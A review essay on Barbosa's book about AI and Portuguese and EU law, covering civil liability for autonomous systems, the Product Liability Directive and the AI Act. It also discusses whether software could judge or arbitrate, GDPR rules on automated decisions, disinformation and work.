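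### The law in December 2026

Barbosa discusses the proposed AI Liability Directive at length and criticizes its article 4, but the directive will not become law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal makes Barbosa's complaint about the lack of strict liability for operators more important, since the EU now has neither such liability nor the help with proof that the proposal would have given people bringing fault-based claims.

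The main European reform is the new Product Liability Directive, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted as *Diretiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers software and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. Manufacturers remain responsible for updates under their control. Morais Leitão's *New rules on product liability* (2024), a Portuguese law firm's briefing, adds that victims can claim for psychological harm and data corruption.

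This would help the pedestrian a great deal. If the robot's manufacturer wrote the program and controlled both the update and the supply of data, it could be liable for a defect in any of them. She would still have to prove that there was a defect, but not which of them it came from. The directive also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Claimants suing manufacturers would therefore still have much of the help that the Commission wanted to provide with article 4. But if the operator collected the bad data independently, the manufacturer may not be liable, which would leave the gap that concerns Barbosa.

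Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. In the French report, Barbosa replies that a company that sells self-learning software knows it may behave unpredictably, so the company should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence. Member states can exclude the defence for specific categories of product, so Portugal could adopt part of her position.

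Portugal has until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, which applies to products marketed after that date. A search found no Portuguese law transposing it, though one may exist. If Portugal misses the deadline, a victim cannot rely directly on the directive against a private manufacturer. Courts would have to apply the Portuguese decree-law of 1989 and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

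Under the AI Act's original timetable, most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Barbosa gives. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A claimant can rely only on duties that already applied when the defendant acted, so any postponement would also delay the use Barbosa wants to make of the Act. The Commission still has the role in classifying systems that she objects to.

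Brazil's Senate passed an amended version of the bill in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies postponed its vote until after the 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, together with 37 related proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Barbosa criticizes the original article 27, so her criticism applies to any future Brazilian law only if it keeps the limit based on participation.

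### Who follows her

Portuguese courts still mostly use adequate causation. Barbosa writes that some important decisions have adopted her approach, but she does not name them, so it is unclear how many there are or whether any involved AI. She reports that courts and jurists have begun, though not unanimously, to accept joint liability when nobody can tell which of several possible wrongdoers caused the harm.

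That trend does not necessarily support imputation. The German civil code has long imposed joint liability in some cases of this kind while still requiring causation. A Portuguese judge could therefore accept Barbosa's result but reject the theory behind it.

In *Responsabilidade Civil Delitual e Inteligência Artificial*, Pereira (2023) also argues for rethinking causation and fault in response to autonomous systems. But Barbosa supervised this Coimbra master's dissertation, so it is weak evidence that her ideas have persuaded independent readers.

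Some foreign scholars disagree with her more fundamentally. She cites the American jurist F. Patrick Hubbard, and the American jurist Neil Richards with the roboticist William Smart, as holding a different view of whether existing liability rules are adequate for robots. Teubner and Anna Beckers accept that reform is needed but want a separate regime for each of the digital risks Teubner distinguishes. They would divide the cost among the participants according to their shares in the network when people and software act together and nobody can locate the error. Barbosa would keep a single theory of imputation and make every human participant with a sphere of risk liable for the whole amount.

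## Data, disinformation, work and decisions by algorithm

Besides the liability rules that apply once something has gone wrong, Barbosa considers which decisions people should leave to software, and 56 pages of the book concern judges and arbitrators. *O papel do jurista no século XXI* (Barbosa, 2026) is the best guide to the chapter on courts because it covers the same topics under almost identical headings. She gave the paper as a lecture in January 2025.

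Two Portuguese cases made the subject urgent for her. Defence lawyers in a case before the Lisbon Court of Appeal suspected that the judges had used AI, because their ruling cited statutes and precedents that did not exist. A sports arbitration award of 31 December 2024 aroused similar suspicions because it cited non-existent works and contained Brazilian expressions.

### What lawyers can delegate

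Barbosa has few objections to software that gathers and sorts legal material. A program can find earlier cases, rank them by similarity and list the differences. This saves time and may help courts treat like cases alike. But she requires that the database be complete, or that lawyers know it isn't and treat it as only one aid. Otherwise they will keep retrieving the same solutions, which she calls a monoculture. She also doubts the rankings, because two cases can share most of their facts and differ in the one that matters legally.

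She also accepts software that advises lawyers or predicts risk, provided it works. Such software can look for hidden liabilities in a company a client wants to buy, or estimate the chance of winning a lawsuit. Litigation funders, who pay a party's costs in return for a share of any winnings, need such estimates for many cases at once.

The evidence she cites on accuracy is mixed. Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues correctly predicted 79% of the European Court of Human Rights rulings they tested. Conor O'Sullivan and Joeran Beel got more than 30% wrong and concluded that their model was unfit to judge. Both teams used text from published judgments, in which the court had already chosen how to present the facts, so predicting the outcome before trial would be harder. A retired judge, João da Silva Miguel, reports in the Supremo Tribunal de Justiça's *Tribunais e Inteligência Artificial* (2023)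 that a 2017 test of predictive software in two French appeal courts was also unpromising. These tests all predate current language models, so they are poor evidence of what software can do now.

Barbosa thinks predicting a decision is different from making one, so accuracy is not her main concern. The American legal realists treated law as a social fact and tried to explain what makes judges decide as they do. Such an explanation helps a lawyer who wants to know what a court will do, but not a judge, who needs a reason to decide one way or the other.

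She therefore rejects an algorithm that decides cases, and she is wary of one that takes over parts of the judge's work. Using a witness's blood pressure to infer that they are lying would interfere with the judge's free evaluation of the evidence. Even deciding which court should hear a case can be difficult. If someone presents a contract for services as an employment contract, the choice of court depends on what the contract really is. She raises no specific objection to automating translation or signature checks.

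The AI Act complicates her division because it classifies systems as high-risk when courts use them to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. A research tool she would accept can therefore carry heavy legal duties when a judge uses it.

### Impartiality and reasons

Barbosa argues that automated judging only moves the problem of impartiality from the judge to the programmer, in reply to supporters who say that a program has no emotions or personal interests. Portuguese law bars judges from cases in which their spouse is a party, and lets the parties challenge a judge who owes one of them money or is a close friend or serious enemy of one of them. No such rules cover programmers, though their choices could bias every case the program decides.

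This is a good objection to automating courts under existing law, but a legislature could answer much of it by extending the rules on conflicts of interest to developers and requiring tests for bias. Such tests are easier to run on software than on judges, because an auditor can submit the same case a thousand times and change only the claimant's name.

Her other procedural objection is that nobody may be able to reconstruct how an opaque system reached its result, including a human judge who reviews the output. This matters because Portuguese judges must justify their rulings on disputed claims, which allows the parties and higher courts to check them.

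The American case of Eric Loomis, which the Supreme Court volume also describes, shows how this can affect a defendant. A Wisconsin court sentenced him after seeing a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose code was secret. He argued that he could not challenge the score's scientific validity and that it took gender and race into account. The state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected his appeal in 2016, partly because a public guide explained that the scores relied largely on criminal history, although it did not explain how the program had calculated his.

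Language models can now write reasons for their answers. That makes the answers easier to criticise, but the stated reasons may not match the process that produced the answer, which can also be true of human judges.

### Why judging is not calculation

Barbosa's methodological objection comes from Castanheira Neves, the Coimbra philosopher behind her idea of the person. In his account, a ruling combines a decision, which is an act of will that settles the dispute, with a judgment in the narrower sense, which weighs the arguments and connects the decision to reasons found in the law. A ruling always involves will, but that will would be arbitrary without this justification.

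Castanheira Neves developed this account against nineteenth-century legal positivism, which reduced law to the rules the state had laid down. A positivist judge interpreted the words of a rule, built concepts from them and deduced the result. Barbosa concedes that software might manage something like this, but she thinks the positivist account misdescribes what judges do, because real disputes rarely match the situation the legislature imagined. The judge has to ask whether the similarities outweigh the differences in light of the rule's purpose and the principles behind it. A rule gets its full meaning only through this comparison, so applying it is part of interpreting it.

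Barbosa's claim that a machine could never do this is less secure. She cites Luciano Floridi, who holds that language models process text statistically without understanding it, and the American jurist Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 2001 that computers cannot reason by analogy because they cannot identify the principles that connect cases. But Sunstein was writing about the technology of his time and allowed that this might change. Barbosa rules it out for the future as well, and that conclusion depends on her wider premises about what machines can do.

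Near the end, Barbosa concedes that her objections would lose their force if people accepted an idea of law that valued only formal consistency. She considers this a real option but a disastrous one, because she believes positivism separated law from justice and so opened the way to despotism.

That history is disputed. The German legal historian Bernd Rüthers showed that judges under the Nazis often reinterpreted old statutes to fit the regime's values rather than simply applying the text. Judges who look beyond the words of a rule can therefore serve a despotic regime too, so Barbosa's argument depends on the right values as well as on a method that makes room for values.

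### A dispute about good faith

An invented case illustrates what her objection covers. A café rents a coffee machine under a contract that lets the supplier cancel and charge €4,000 if a payment is more than ten days late. The café has paid about two weeks late for two years, and the supplier has never complained. When rental prices rise, the supplier cancels after another late payment and demands the €4,000.

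Software compares the case with 100 earlier disputes over similar clauses and finds that suppliers won 90 of them. The café's lawyer can use this to advise on a settlement. If the chance of losing is 90%, the expected loss is €3,600 before legal costs, so settling for €2,000 looks attractive. Barbosa would not object to that advice.

The judge, however, has to consider article 334 of the Portuguese civil code, which prohibits people from exercising a right in a way that clearly exceeds the limits of good faith. The supplier's long silence may have led the café to believe that late payment was acceptable, and the judge can't dismiss that possibility just because 90 other suppliers won.

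A better program might also read the correspondence and find that the supplier had tolerated late payment for over a year in 12 of the 100 disputes, and that the customer won nine of those. The forecast would then change from a 90% chance that the supplier will win to a 75% chance that the café will. In the three cases that customers lost, the supplier had given a clear warning. In the café's case, an employee once said on the telephone that the company would "prefer" earlier payment. Somebody still has to decide whether that was enough of a warning to make the café's reliance unreasonable.

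Barbosa's objection combines worries about the quality of the result, the reasons for it and who has the authority to decide. Better systems clearly weaken the worry about quality. They also weaken the worry about reasons, because a current language model can discuss article 334, distinguish the three lost cases and explain why the telephone call matters. If a ruling's legitimacy comes from its justification, as Castanheira Neves's account suggests, it is hard to see why a sound justification should count for less because software wrote it.

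Some evidence suggests that models judge differently from people. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did. This fits Barbosa's description of machines as formalists. It gives less support to her picture of human judging, since sympathy for a party is not the kind of value she wants judges to apply.

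The worry about authority would still apply even if the technology improved. For Barbosa, law belongs to a community whose members make ethical demands on each other and are answerable for how they respond. The café's owner is therefore entitled to a ruling from someone who shares that responsibility. This is her best argument, and it would have been clearer if she had separated it from her predictions about computers. By this reasoning, a judge could use a model's draft but would have to read it before signing.

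### When the parties choose who decides

Arbitration is a harder case because the parties agree to it. Barbosa asks in a heading whether software could be a "judge-arbitrator". Her methodological objections take up 18 of the chapter's 30 pages and include a section on the arbitrator's role. In another heading she describes the ruling as the product of both judicial and arbitral activity, so she evidently sees the two as closely related. The table of contents does not show how much weight she gives to the parties' consent.

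Consent matters a good deal to the argument about authority. If the café and the supplier both want a quick answer from software, neither can easily complain that no human decided. Portuguese arbitration law also lets them waive written reasons, which removes much of the procedural objection about justification. But the café may have had no real choice if the arbitration clause was in the supplier's standard terms. An award also has the force of a court judgment, so the state has an interest in how the arbitrator reached it.

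Article 9 of Portugal's 2011 arbitration statute requires arbitrators to be natural persons with full legal capacity, so a program cannot currently be one. The café and the supplier could still agree by contract to accept a program's answer, but that answer would not be an arbitral award. The legislature could change the statute, and then the philosophical disagreement would matter.

Practice elsewhere is moving towards a compromise. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing its work. Under Barbosa's argument about authority, this would be acceptable only if the human arbitrator really reconsidered the case.

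### Other Portuguese views of the AI judge

Henrique Araújo, then president of the Portuguese Supreme Court, reached a similar conclusion when he opened the court's colloquium in May 2023, where Vera Lúcia Raposo also spoke about the AI judge. He said that the intelligence behind judicial decisions would always belong to judges, but that AI could help them with calculations, searches for precedents and checks for logical contradictions. He was slightly more open to automation than Barbosa, because he could imagine it in cases that require very little judicial work, if the process were transparent and respected fundamental rights. He did not mention her, so the similarity is not evidence that she influenced him.

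In her master's dissertation at Portucalense University, *A Inteligência Artificial e o Direito*, Pires (2023) is more enthusiastic. She expects many courts to adopt AI soon and thinks the important questions are when and how far. She sees AI both as a "co-bot" that supports human judges and as a robot that could replace them. She also thinks it can be more objective than they are, which Barbosa denies because of the programmer's influence.

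Barbosa complains that Portuguese writers swing between enthusiasm and scepticism without examining the subject in depth. Araújo and Pires fit neither extreme very well, since both, like her, would accept some help from AI. The practical disagreement is about how much.

### Personal data and automated decisions

Barbosa values data protection mainly because it protects other rights. In *Proteção de dados e inteligência artificial*, Barbosa (2023) describes it as an advance guard for privacy, equality, identity and freedom. In her example, a bank discovers that a customer often searches for ways to protect himself if he breaks a contract, and then refuses him a loan or charges him a higher rate.

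In *Dos expert systems aos data systems AI*, Barbosa (2021) considers consent, the usual safeguard, inadequate. People rarely read privacy notices, and even those who do cannot foresee what an algorithm will infer from apparently harmless data. A list of food purchases, for example, may reveal something about a person's health. She considers data processing necessary and often beneficial and does not want to ban it, but she thinks some decisions need stronger protection.

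Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Barbosa reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. An employee who approves every result without being able to influence it does not count as human involvement. The same test would be sensible for a judge who signs a draft written by an AI model.

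Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score, so a company cannot always avoid article 22 by leaving the final step to someone else.

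Compensation is uncertain when a lawful automated decision turns out to be discriminatory. The regulation presumes that the organisation controlling the data was at fault, but Barbosa points out that the organisation escapes liability if it broke no duty and the algorithm worked normally. She finds product liability awkward because the company that wrote the program may not be the one using it, and she mentions doubts about whether an algorithm is a product. The new Product Liability Directive removes those doubts, but discrimination alone does not trigger liability under it. A rejected job applicant may do better under equality law. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on proof of fault.

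Judging by the two articles, the book's pages on generative algorithms are probably new to the second edition. In the 2021 article, Barbosa listed intrusion into private life, discrimination, personalised prices and the manipulation of information as the main risks. In the 2023 article, whose subtitle mentions ChatGPT, she repeated most of this list and added emotional manipulation and the falsehoods that generative algorithms produce.

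### Disinformation and platforms

The data articles also explain why disinformation belongs in a book about AI. Barbosa calls it "boxing" when companies use a person's profile to decide what that person sees. This limits the choice of products and can also hide some political opinions. She thinks hiding opinions treats citizens like minors and threatens the free development of their personality. Generative systems add to the problem by producing falsehoods that others can spread.

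These remarks do not show how she would balance fighting falsehood with protecting free speech. The book's table of contents shows only that she discusses freedom of expression and the legal relevance of truth before fake news and the control of news, which gets four pages.

The section on social networks separates liability to third parties from liability to users. For example, someone defamed by a false post may want the platform to pay for leaving it online, while the person who wrote the post may want compensation if the platform removes it. A rule that makes platforms very cautious about defamation will tend to produce more complaints from users. Barbosa gives eight pages to third parties and about three to users. A search found no separate article by her on disinformation.

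### Work

The same search found no article by Barbosa on AI and employment, but her data papers include examples about work. She mentions discrimination at work as a risk of using personal data and cites European guidance that counts a decision as significant if it denies someone a job opportunity or puts them at a serious disadvantage. Article 22 could therefore apply to an employer that let software reject applicants without human involvement.

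The book's final chapter is broader, covering discrimination, privacy and, in its last ten pages, ways of combating insecure employment. The heading does not specify which workers or remedies Barbosa has in mind.
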